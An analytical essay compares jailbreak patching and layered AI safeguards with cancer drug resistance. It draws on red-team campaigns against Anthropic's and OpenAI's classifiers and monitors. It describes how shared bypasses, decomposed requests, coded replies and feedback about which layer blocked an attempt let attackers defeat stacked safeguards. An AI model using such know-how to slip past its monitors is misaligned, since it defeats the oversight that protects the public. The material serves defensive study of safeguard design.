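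The saved sample would have to be large to include rare families of attacks. If a family accounts for a fraction f of successful attacks, a random sample of n attacks misses it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A sample of 3,000 would miss a one-in-a-thousand family about 5% of the time. To be equally sure of catching a one-in-a-million family, the developer would need three million attacks.

Luria and Delbrück's statistic would work badly here. Someone who invents a bypass after the patch can quickly write dozens of variants, so jackpots (unusually high counts) would appear even if every replacement was created in response to the patch. Differences in skill between red teams would also make the counts uneven.

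There is some evidence that replacements for a patched jailbreak exist before the patch. Three of the rarer jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had collected kept working after OpenAI's November 2023 update. Gray Swan, an AI security company, collects attacks through public red-teaming competitions and tests each new model with them. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of getting help with chemical weapons in one attempt at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Unless Gray Swan adapts its attacks to each model, most of these successes probably came from attacks older than the model. They show that a new release doesn't defeat all existing attacks, but they don't show how many more people would devise in response.

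Amazon's technique probably counts, loosely, as an attack that already existed. It was close to what programmers ask for every day, so similar requests were probably common before anyone thought of them as a jailbreak.

Anthropic had only a short time to check what replaced the patched jailbreak. It keeps Fable 5 customer data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and all traffic from before the patch dates from 9 to 12 June. If the company deleted that traffic on schedule, it had until about 12 July to search it for any jailbreak family that became common after the model's return.

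### Does patching raise the cost of an attack?

Patching makes lasting progress only if new jailbreaks become harder to find. The best evidence that this can happen comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which compared two systems released six months apart. An expert took about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later system, although the attacks worked about equally well once found.

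This figure comes from comparing only two systems, in one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. The institute says that protection varies greatly with the developer, the type of request and whether the model is open-weight. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the increase came from patches, because the later system may have had better classifiers or extra layers of safeguards from the start.

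The institute reports that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. If the developers patched most of these before release, the patches would have left later attackers with fewer easy options.

Several of the institute's 2026 posts concern other problems and don't extend the 40-fold comparison to newer systems, but FAR.AI's more recent tests show that the gap between developers can be just as large. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 46 times as high.

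A simple calculation suggests how much patches could contribute. Suppose an attacker tries techniques at random and a fraction q of them work, so that finding one takes 1/q tries on average. If a patch stops a share s of the working techniques, it multiplies the number of tries by

1 ÷ (1 − s)

A patch that stops a tenth of the working techniques raises the effort of finding one that still works by only 11%. To raise it 40-fold, developers would have to stop 97.5% of them, which would take 35 patches if each stopped a tenth of those that remained.

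Real attackers start with techniques they know or can look up rather than searching at random, so some patches are much more valuable than others. Blocking the easiest techniques can sharply increase the effort an attack takes, even if hundreds of obscure ones still work. For example, if the earlier of the institute's two systems hadn't had a publicly known weakness, the expert would have had to look for something new.

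Patches accumulate in this way only if developers carry them over to new models. OpenAI's retests of old jailbreaks can help check whether they do. A separate question is whether using several layers of safeguards at once would work better than adding one patch after another. Cancer researchers have studied the equivalent question for drugs.

An expert may spend seven hours finding a new jailbreak, which other people can then copy in minutes. The search time behind each day of access therefore depends on how quickly the developer patches it. If the jailbreak works for a month, the attacker has spent about 14 minutes searching for each day of access. If the developer blocks it after a day, the attacker has spent the full seven hours on that one day. Fast patching can therefore make continued access time-consuming even when each new jailbreak is no harder to find than the last.

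Repeated patching probably makes jailbreaking harder when developers keep old fixes, respond quickly and block whole families of attacks. The large differences between developers suggest that much of the industry doesn't yet get this benefit. But developers can't keep making jailbreaking harder with patches like the one for Fable 5 if each patch makes the model refuse more harmless requests. They would have to reverse some of those refusals by retraining, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier.

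## What does combination therapy predict for layered safeguards?

Doctors combine cancer drugs because a cell that survives one will usually die from another, and developers layer safeguards for much the same reason. The success of either approach depends mostly on whether a single change can defeat every defence. For tumours, a fairly simple formula shows how much difference this makes.

### Counting the cells that resist two drugs

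Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, modelled a tumour that grows from a single cell until doctors find it and start treatment. Cells in the model divide, die and mutate at random. Using scans of melanoma patients and earlier measurements, the team estimated that a cell divides 0.14 times a day, or about once a week, and dies 0.13 times a day. Because these rates are so close, most new lines of cells die out by chance, and the fraction that survives is s = 1 − 0.13/0.14, or about 0.071.

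Suppose that one specific mutation makes a cell resistant to a drug. When treatment starts, the chance that a given cell carries it is about

μ = (u/s) × log(Ms)

where M is the number of cells, log is the natural logarithm, and u is the chance of that mutation at each division, about one in a billion.

We can derive this by tracing a cell's ancestry back to the first cancer cell. The tumour grows by about 1% a day, so it takes about log(Ms)/0.01 days to reach M cells, which is 2,040 days (five and a half years) for ten billion cells. At 0.14 divisions a day, about 285 divisions separate the cell from its first ancestor. Each had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the mutation, so μ is about 285 in a billion.

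Now suppose doctors give two drugs. Let n₁ be the number of mutations that resist only the first drug, n₂ the number that resist only the second, and n₁₂ the number that resist both. The expected number of cells that resist both drugs is about

M × n₁₂ × μ, if at least one mutation resists both

M × n₁ × n₂ × μ², if none does

In the first case a cell needs one mutation. In the second it needs two separate ones, so the tiny number μ appears twice. Earlier studies suggest that about 50 different mutations can make a cell resistant to a typical targeted drug. For a tumour of ten billion cells, the formulas then give these averages:

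| Drugs given together | Resistant cells if no mutation resists more than one drug | Resistant cells if one extra mutation resists them all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 143,000 | 146,000 |
| Two | 2 | 2,900 |
| Three | 0.00003 | 2,900 |

A single mutation that confers resistance to both drugs makes doubly resistant cells about 1,400 times as common. The number of mutations that confer resistance to only one drug then hardly matters. Each drug would need about 1,900 of them before acquiring resistance in two steps produced as many doubly resistant cells as the one shared mutation does.

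Individual tumours vary widely around these averages, as Luria and Delbrück's bacterial cultures did. Bozic and colleagues' formula for the chance that a tumour contains any doubly resistant cells gives only about 4% for tumours this size if no single mutation confers resistance to both drugs. Those few tumours would have about 50 such cells each, which makes the average two. If one mutation does confer resistance to both, practically every tumour would have some doubly resistant cells.

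### Twenty-two patients

Bozic and colleagues then estimated tumour sizes from scans of 22 patients with advanced cancer, of whom eight had melanoma, seven had pancreatic cancer and seven had colorectal cancer. Each patient had between 850 million and 260 billion cancer cells. They calculated how likely treatment was to fail to eradicate all of a patient's tumours.

One drug would fail in all 22 patients. With two drugs that share no mutation, the chance of failure would range from 0.1% to 28% depending on the patient, and about 20 patients could expect a cure. If the drugs shared just one mutation, they would almost certainly fail in 19 patients and would have a 12% to 32% chance of curing each of the three with the smallest tumours. The expected number of cures would then be less than one.

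These predictions are based on real tumour sizes, but nobody treated the patients this way. They depend on how fast cells turn over. If cells divided every day rather than every week, two drugs would fail in 37% of the patients even without a shared mutation. The main result, that a shared mutation ruins the combination, holds at all the growth rates the team tried.

It may be hard to find two drugs with no resistance mutation in common. Bozic and colleagues point out that some cells make more of the proteins that pump drugs out, which protects them against many drugs at once. Others survive because extra growth signals make up for those a drug blocks.

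### When a third drug adds nothing

Chronic myeloid leukaemia gives a real example of a shared mutation. Imatinib, dasatinib and nilotinib all block the same cancer-causing protein. More than 50 mutations cause resistance to only one of these drugs, but one called T315I causes resistance to all three.

*Combination of Two but Not Three Current Targeted Drugs Can Improve Therapy* (Komarova, Katouli and Wodarz, 2009) simulated treatment with one, two and three of these drugs. Two worked better than one, because the second drug killed the many cells that resisted only the first. The third drug added nothing, because nearly all the cells that survived two drugs carried the T315I mutation and so survived the third. The third drug would help only if at least 1,000 mutations conferred resistance to each drug separately, far more than researchers have found.

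Two drugs can therefore be worth combining even when they share a weakness. In the table above, the second drug reduces the number of resistant cells about fifty-fold, from 146,000 to 2,900. A reduction of that size may cure a small tumour or lengthen a remission, but 2,900 cells are enough to regrow a large tumour.

Komarova and colleagues also tested other patterns of resistance. They found that a third drug does help when each pair of drugs has a different mutation that resists both, but no mutation resists all three. A drug that killed T315I cells would help too, and the team recommended combining any such drug with two of the existing ones. The value of an extra drug therefore depends on whether it kills the cells that survive the others, and its success rate when used alone is a poor guide to that.

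### One drug after another

Doctors often give targeted drugs in sequence, switching when the cancer returns. Bozic and colleagues compared this with giving two drugs together from the start, in simulated tumours of a billion cells. If no single mutation caused resistance to both drugs, the combination succeeded in 99.9% of cases and the sequence in none. If one mutation did, the combination succeeded in 26% of cases and the sequence still in none.

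Sequential treatment fails because the tumour can acquire resistance to one drug at a time. The first drug kills most of the tumour, but the cells that resist it multiply until the tumour is as large as before and every cell resists that drug. By the earlier arithmetic, more than 10,000 of these cells will also have acquired resistance to the second drug, and they will survive when doctors switch to it. When doctors give the drugs together, a cell that resists only one of them dies before it can leave enough descendants for a second mutation to become likely.

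However, giving drugs in sequence can work better than combining them if some mutations protect against both. Dabi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*, simulated a sequence in which doctors switch drugs when the tumour is near its smallest, instead of waiting for it to return. When no mutation resisted both drugs, giving them together still worked better, even at half the dose of each. But when a tenth of resistance mutations gave half-strength protection against both drugs, the sequence wiped out the tumour in 63% of simulations, compared with 10% for the combination at half doses.

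Under a full dose of the first drug, cells that are fully resistant to it outcompete cells with half-strength protection against both drugs. The half-protected cells become rare or disappear, and the second drug then kills the remaining cells. This works only when mutations that protect against both drugs give partial protection. Both strategies failed more often as that protection approached full strength.

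The exception probably doesn't apply to safeguards. The method depends on the first drug removing cells that could resist the second, but attackers can save an attack that has stopped working and try it again later.

### A combination that cures

R-CHOP is a five-drug treatment that often cures diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Doctors usually give drugs of this type together, every two or three weeks for six to eight cycles, according to *Ultrasensitive response explains the benefit of combination chemotherapy despite drug antagonism*.

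In *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing*, Palmer, Chidley and Sorger (2019) tested two explanations for R-CHOP's success. One was synergy, in which drugs kill more cells together than their separate effects predict. They found no significant synergy in lymphoma cells grown in the laboratory, and some of the drugs weakened each other.

The other explanation was that few cells resist more than one of the drugs. The team caused random mutations in a million cells, gave each a DNA barcode to track its descendants, and divided the descendants among cultures that each received one drug. Between 2,000 and 13,000 of the million clones resisted each drug. Only 30 to 300 resisted any particular pair, and no more than ten resisted any three. None resisted all four of the drugs that killed cells in the laboratory. The team couldn't properly test the fifth drug,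 a steroid, because it only slowed the cells' growth in the laboratory.

Palmer and colleagues measured cross-resistance on a scale from 0 to 1:

cross-resistance = (observed overlap − chance overlap) ÷ (largest possible overlap − chance overlap)

A score of 0 means that clones resist both drugs only as often as expected by chance. A score of 1 means that every clone resistant to the drug with fewer resistant clones also resists the other drug. R-CHOP scored 0.016 in this experiment and 0.05 in further experiments that turned individual genes down or up.

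With so little overlap, the drugs' effects multiply. If each of two drugs kills 99% of cells, and the survivors overlap only by chance, the pair kills 99.99%. A patient may have more than ten billion lymphoma cells, so Palmer and colleagues estimate that each drug has to reduce the number 100- to 1,000-fold.

This is good evidence that a combination can cure cancer without synergy, although cells in a dish leave out much of what happens in a patient. In particular, the experiments didn't include immune cells, and one of the drugs works partly by directing them to attack the cancer.

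The treatment's history also suggests that adding drugs doesn't always help. Three drugs cured some patients, four cured more, and R-CHOP's five cured more still. But a seven-drug treatment did no better than the four-drug one. Palmer and colleagues suggest that some of the seven may not have worked in many patients, that side effects may have forced doctors to reduce doses, or that the same cells may have resisted several of the drugs.

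### Two layers with a shared bypass

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If each of two layers misses 1 attack in 100, and the misses are independent, 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both.

Now suppose that 1 attack in 1,000 uses a shared bypass, a technique that defeats both layers, and that the layers treat all other attacks independently as before. The fraction that gets through is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0011

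or about 1 in 900. For a million attacks, the numbers that get through are:

| Safeguard layers | No shared bypass | Shared bypass in 1 attack in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 10,990 |
| Two | 100 | 1,100 |
| Three | 1 | 1,001 |

In the last column, a third layer with the same weakness stops fewer than a tenth of the attacks that got past the first two, much as the third leukaemia drug added nothing. A less effective layer with a different weakness would stop far more of them. If it missed 1 attack in 20, whether or not the attack used the shared bypass, only 1 attack in 18,000 would get past all three layers.

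In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) make a similar argument about methods for preventing AI systems from causing harm. If ten methods each fail a tenth of the time, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten if their failures always coincided. They conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method that fails in different circumstances from the others.

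Even a small overlap matters when each layer misses few attacks. On Palmer and colleagues' scale, the shared bypass in the table amounts to a cross-resistance of only 0.09. The R-CHOP drugs overlapped even less in the barcode experiment, at 0.016. If two layers that each miss 1% of attacks had that little overlap, about 1 in 3,900 attacks would get past both, 2.6 times as many as if the layers failed independently.

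*CivicShield* (2026), a proposed design for government chatbots, assumes that, for any two layers, shared failures make up at most 15% of the better layer's failures. If each layer misses 1% of attacks, this allows up to 15 shared failures in 10,000 attacks, compared with one from independent failures. The estimate of overall safety would then depend almost entirely on whether 15% is the right figure.

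There are good reasons to expect some overlap in what the layers miss. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, note that text an input classifier can't parse may also defeat the output classifier, so developers can't multiply miss rates measured in English to predict how well a system protects users in India. Defences built separately can also fail together. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested programs written independently to do the same job and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two AI systems that check the same actions can also share blind spots.

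The figure of 1 in 900 also describes only the first round of attacks. In this example, a shared bypass always works, while other attacks work once in 10,000 tries. If people copy techniques in proportion to their success, as the replicator equation assumes, the share of attacks that use the bypass would jump from 0.1% to 91% in one round. Real attackers would switch more slowly, but they would still move toward the bypass. The 2,900 resistant cells in the tumour likewise matter because they multiply.

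Using different layers may cause more false refusals. If each of two classifiers blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, together they block 0.1% when they make the same mistakes and almost 0.2% when they make different ones. To keep the total at 0.1%, a developer would then have to loosen both thresholds, as doctors reduce doses when side effects add up. Different layers are probably still worth using in most cases, because in this example they at most double the false refusals, whereas removing the shared bypass reduces successful attacks elevenfold.

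### What happens when attackers get feedback

The calculations above assume that an attacker learns only whether each attempt worked. With two independent layers that each miss 1 in 100 attacks, such an attacker needs 10,000 attempts on average.

Suppose instead that the system reveals which layer blocked an attempt, and that the attacker can combine partial successes. After about 100 tries, one gets past the first layer. The attacker keeps the part that worked and varies the rest, and after about 100 more tries, one gets past the second layer too. The total is about 200 tries instead of 10,000.

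In general, if each of k layers misses a fraction p of attacks, the average number of tries is

1 ÷ pᵏ without feedback

k ÷ p with feedback

A third layer raises the number of tries from 10,000 to a million without feedback, but only from 200 to 300 with it. The layers are equally good in both cases, but with feedback the tries needed for each layer add up instead of multiplying.

This is why feedback about which layer acted resembles giving drugs one after another. In sequential treatment, a cell that resists only the first drug survives and multiplies, and its descendants need just one more mutation to resist both. With feedback, an attacker whose attack gets past only the first layer learns what to keep and needs just one more improvement. Hiding which layer acted is like giving both drugs together, since the attacker can't distinguish an attack that beats one layer from an attack that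 beats none, just as a cell that resists only one drug dies like any other.

A developer who releases layers one at a time gives attackers a similar advantage, even if the system never reveals which layer blocked a request. Attackers can find a technique that beats the first layer while it is the only one, then adapt it when the second is added. But waiting to release two layers together leaves the model without the first in the meantime. A developer launching a new model can avoid this problem by having all the layers in place before anyone attacks it.

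The 200-try figure is a best case for the attacker. Partial successes may not combine, because a change that gets an attack past the second layer may make the first layer catch it again. Feedback also matters less when there is a shared bypass. An attacker with no feedback would then need about 900 tries rather than 10,000, so hiding the layers would multiply the work by four to five instead of fifty.

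Login systems have the same problem. Many require two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code. PCI SSC's *Understanding New PCI Guidance on MFA*, from the council that sets security standards for card payments, recommends that a system not reveal whether either proof was right until the user has submitted both. If the system checks them one after another, each step depends on a single proof, according to PCI SSC's *Is "two-step" authentication the same as "two-factor" or "multi-factor" authentication?*.

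The council does allow systems to reveal that one proof was right, but PCI SSC (2024) recommends that these systems ask first for something that changes every session, such as a one-time code. A thief who gets the code right can't reuse it next time because it will have changed. Similarly, a developer who can't hide which layer blocked a request could change the first layer often enough that requests that once got past it no longer do.

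Hiding which layer blocked a request is harder for a chatbot than for a login page. When an output classifier cuts off a reply halfway through, the user can see that the request got past the input classifier and that the model had started to answer. Differences in the wording or timing of refusals may also reveal the layer. *STACK* (2025), a study of attacks on layered safeguards, recommends preventing attackers from identifying the component that blocked them. Doing so also gives honest users less help in understanding why their harmless requests were refused.

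Hiding the layers is more useful when the developer also monitors accounts. If the developer bans each account after 20 blocked attempts, an attacker who needs 200 tries uses up about ten accounts, while one who needs 10,000 uses up about 500. Getting ten accounts is easy, but getting 500 without attracting attention is probably much harder.

### Predictions to test

If layered safeguards behave like drug combinations, researchers should find the following:

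1. Two layers that work in different ways will together miss fewer attacks than two similar layers, even if each of the similar ones does somewhat better alone. To check this, researchers need to run the same attacks against each layer and count the ones that both miss. Separate miss rates can't settle it.
2. Attackers will need more tries to defeat layers that a developer introduces together than the same layers introduced one at a time. Two equally skilled red teams could test this if each faced the same final system and only one had practised on the earlier versions.
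3. Attackers will need many more tries when they can't tell which layer blocked them, and the difference will grow with each independent layer. If it stays small, the likely reasons are that attackers can't combine partial successes or that they have a shared bypass.
4. Shared bypasses will account for most successful attacks on layered systems, even if few attempts use them. In the two-layer example, they account for 91% of successes but only 0.1% of attempts. Adding a layer with the same weakness should therefore barely change the attack success rate, while fixing the shared bypass should cut it sharply.

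## Do the layers in real safeguards fail independently?

Published tests suggest that the layers in real safeguards fail only partly independently. Layers that work in different ways seem to share fewer mistakes than layers that work alike, which matches the first prediction. But most tests measure how often attacks beat the whole system, and few record which attacks each layer missed. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's two generations of Constitutional Classifiers and from outside tests of OpenAI's models.

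### From a pair of classifiers to a cascade

Sharma and colleagues guarded a Claude model with an input classifier and an output classifier. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not ask about, and had another model generate training examples from it. The team invited 405 people to attack an early version for rewards of up to $15,000. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total, and none got detailed answers to all ten questions. The early version refused many harmless requests, so the team trained a more practical pair of classifiers that refused far fewer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, though participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

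Cunningham and colleagues later found two kinds of attack that beat this design. One breaks harmful material into parts that look innocent separately, and the other gets the model to disguise its reply. Both exploit a weakness that the input and output classifiers share, which is that neither checks the request and the reply together. Sharma's team had partly foreseen this and trained the input classifier to block requests for coded replies, because the output classifier might not be able to interpret them. An attack that also hid the request could get past both classifiers, much as one mutation can protect a cell from two drugs.

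The exchange classifier closes the gap by reading both sides of the conversation. The two-stage cascade reduced the compute this takes, and the production system reduced it further by using a linear probe as the first stage. Anthropic ran a red-teaming campaign against each design, including a rebuilt version of the original pair of classifiers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries (95% range) | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
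|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output pair | 13 | 695,000 | 19 (10 to 32) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) | 28 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

### What such small counts can show

The ranges in the table assume that vulnerabilities turn up at random at a steady rate, so the counts follow a Poisson distribution. A count of one is then compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6, which is why the range in the last row is so wide.

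All four ranges overlap. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable, and their 14 vulnerabilities had fallen at random among the 893,000 queries, the last system would have had one or none about 15% of the time. Anthropic would have needed roughly a million queries against each system to reliably detect a real difference of this size. The exchange classifier and the cascade had nearly identical rates, but one could still be several times better than the other.

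Comparing the original pair with the three newer systems as a group is more informative, because all three newer systems read both sides of the conversation. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the pair's rate. A gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time, so this is moderate evidence that the newer approach helps.

The real uncertainty is larger, because one person may send thousands of queries while refining a single attack. The campaigns also differed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, gave participants the old questions with their marking schemes, and stopped charging queries against a credit allowance. The marking schemes should help attackers. Free queries encourage waste, which lowers the rate per query without making the system safer.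 The model behind the classifiers also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5.

Measuring effort in hours gives a different ranking. Four of the attacks on the original pair were universal, and red-teamers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The one universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of the cascade or the production system, but the high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours, and the one in the production system took 30.

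The production system is probably more robust than the original pair, and it takes about one-thirtieth as much computation to run. The saving in computation is much more certain than the gain in robustness, because Anthropic can measure it directly.

### Do different classifiers miss different attacks?

Cunningham and colleagues tested several classifiers on the same 7,000 or so exchanges from human red-teaming. They compared a linear probe, which reads the protected model's activations, with two external classifiers, which are separate models that read the conversation's text. One external classifier was about a third the size of the other.

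The team measured how closely each pair agreed when ranking the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe agreed less with the larger external classifier than the smaller external classifier did, which suggests that the probe's errors were more independent of the larger classifier's.

The team then averaged the scores of each pair of classifiers, and set every classifier and every pair to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Combining the probe with the larger external classifier let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either did alone. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly, although that pair takes more compute. The team chose the weights for each average on the same exchanges it used for the test, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights worked almost as well for the best pair.

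This fits the first prediction, but the test was easy. The probe was also more accurate than the smaller external classifier, which may partly explain why it was the better partner. A harder test would compare pairing a classifier with a weaker but different partner to pairing it with a stronger but similar one.

Agreement in ranking is also a poor guide to how many attacks two classifiers both miss. Suppose two classifiers give their lowest suspicion scores to the same 1% of attacks and rank the other 99% in unrelated orders. The correlation between their rankings would be only 0.03 (0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement). Yet if each classifier missed 1% of attacks, both would miss the same ones. The improvement from averaging is therefore better evidence of independence than the correlation.

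Selection may exaggerate that improvement. Anthropic's earlier red-teamers attacked systems guarded by external classifiers. If the 7,000 exchanges came from those campaigns, the successful attacks were those that fooled external classifiers, and nobody had yet tried to fool a probe. Similarly, a new drug may kill cells that survived an old one, but doctors can't infer from this how many cells will resist the new drug once patients start taking it.

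Anthropic argues that probes are inherently harder to fool, because an attacker can influence what the model writes more easily than how it represents a request internally. The red-teamers who attacked the production system faced a probe and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which is some evidence for this, but one count isn't enough to confirm it.

### How trained classifiers can share a bypass

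Even a probe and an external classifier can miss the same attacks, because Anthropic trained both on examples generated from the same constitution. If the constitution omits a dangerous topic, or the examples omit a style of attack, neither classifier learns to recognise it. For the comparison above, the probe also learned from labels assigned by another Constitutional Classifier, so it may have copied some of that classifier's mistakes. More of the same data may not help, since Anthropic trained the probe on about a quarter of the examples and found that using more did not improve it.

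Classifiers can also fail together because they run on the same software. During the first trial, Sharma and colleagues traced an apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the reply. A better classifier would not have fixed the error. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

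Stronger attackers have beaten layered systems. Expert red-teamers outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In *STACK*, a staged attack succeeded 71% of the time against a layered system that a standard attack never beat. An automated attack later evaded deployed classifiers.

These results show that a low success rate for ordinary attacks is weak evidence that the layers fail independently, because the rate can rise sharply when someone designs an attack with the layers in mind. They don't show whether the attackers used one shared bypass or defeated the layers separately.

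### Two ways to combine classifiers

The stages of a cascade also combine differently from the drugs in a combination. Suppose two classifiers make independent mistakes, and each misses 1% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests. If either can block a request, as either drug can kill a cell, the pair misses 0.01% of attacks but refuses about 2% of harmless requests. If both must flag a request before the system blocks it, as in a cascade, the pair misses about 2% of attacks but refuses only 0.01% of harmless requests.

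Anthropic's production system is closer to the second arrangement, so its main benefit is fewer false refusals while using little compute. The designers limit the extra missed attacks by setting a low threshold for flagging traffic at the first stage. That stage sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second, around 110 times as much as the system finally refuses. An attack avoids the second stage only if it looks less suspicious than roughly the most suspicious 5% of ordinary traffic.

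The probe still has a great deal of influence. The second stage gives its score a weight of 0.55 and the external classifier's 0.45. An attack that partly fools the probe therefore has an advantage at both stages, and one that fools it completely never reaches the external classifier. If probes turn out to share a weakness, it will harm this design more than one in which the external classifier checks everything.

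### Tests of OpenAI's layers

OpenAI combines layers in both ways. A dangerous request has to get past both the model's refusal training and a separate monitor, so those two layers work like two drugs. The monitor is a cascade. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model judges whether they break the rules. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make their failures less correlated.

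The company also reports how often the monitor catches harmful material in the request, in the reply and overall, using a deliberately difficult set of examples. If "overall" means the monitor caught either the request or the reply, and all three figures come from the same conversations, they give a rough measure of cross-resistance on Palmer and colleagues' scale.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
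| Missed when checking the request | 12.3% | 25.1% |
| Missed when checking the reply | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Expected to miss both, if independent | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| Missed overall | 5.2% | 19.4% |
| Cross-resistance (0 = chance, 1 = complete) | 0.44 | 0.95 |

In cybersecurity, checking the request as well as the reply added almost nothing. The two checks had a high score, whereas the drugs in R-CHOP scored 0.016 in the barcode experiment. The high score is unsurprising because the same monitor makes both checks, but it shows that a developer may gain little from using one monitor twice.

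Outside testers have repeatedly broken the whole system. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

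OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 more heavily before release, using over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, the model completed 83% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark when blocking was off, 10% when it was on, and none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. Yet the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones it received, but the institute expects to find similar ones.

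The institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and its exact rules, and they learned each classifier's verdict as they worked. This kind of feedback should make layers much easier to defeat, so an outsider would probably need longer. To test the third prediction, OpenAI could have a second, equally skilled team work without feedback and compare the number of attempts each team needed.

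GPT-6 Astra did better in OpenAI's published tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which stage had blocked them. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added safeguards against them. The card's red-teaming section includes no test by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers broke GPT-5.6 in every round, so it doesn't show whether they would have failed this time.

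SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the clearest case of one layer failing while another held. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, tested several versions of the model with requests for help evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version refused 2.1% of the requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. The system blocked every request when the full safeguards were on.

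The classifiers still worked on these requests even though the model's refusal training had failed. But the requests weren't jailbreaks designed to fool both layers, so this is better evidence of protection against a developer's mistake than against an attacker.

It also shows that a layered system can hide a broken layer. Anyone who tested only the complete system would have seen 100% refusals and concluded that every layer worked, even though a single bypass of the classifiers would have been enough to get help. SecureBio found the problem because OpenAI let it test the layers separately. Before releasing the model on 17 November, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

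### False refusals as toxicity

Just as side effects limit drug treatment, false refusals limit how many layers a developer can use and how strict each can be. The early classifiers that withstood 3,000 hours of red-teaming refused too many harmless requests for routine use. The more practical version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its usefulness. Their production system refuses 0.05% of traffic.

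These small percentages matter because real attacks are so rare. Suppose 10 requests in a million are attacks and the safeguards block all of them. A refusal rate of 0.05% then also blocks 490 harmless requests per million, and a rate of 0.38% blocks 3,790. The extra 3,300 refusals would be worthwhile only if they stopped attacks that the looser setting missed.

Better training and thresholds, rather than the new design, seem to account for most of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. The original pair refused only 0.073% of traffic when Anthropic rebuilt it for the later comparison, although the figures were measured in different periods and under different rules. A developer can therefore make room for another layer's refusals by improving the existing layers.

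An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused most. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, even when all were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. If all the production system's refusals fell on the 1% of traffic most concerned with advanced science, it would refuse one in 20 of those requests.

SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models show the trade-off. GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The share of hazardous requests that got through roughly halved, while false refusals rose almost fivefold. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how dangerous the missed requests were, and OpenAI notes that SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol's answers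 varied widely in risk.

OpenAI has deliberately accepted such drawbacks. It blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity with GPT-5.6 Sol as with earlier models, and it let users retry blocked requests on a weaker model. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and might interrupt work unrelated to security.

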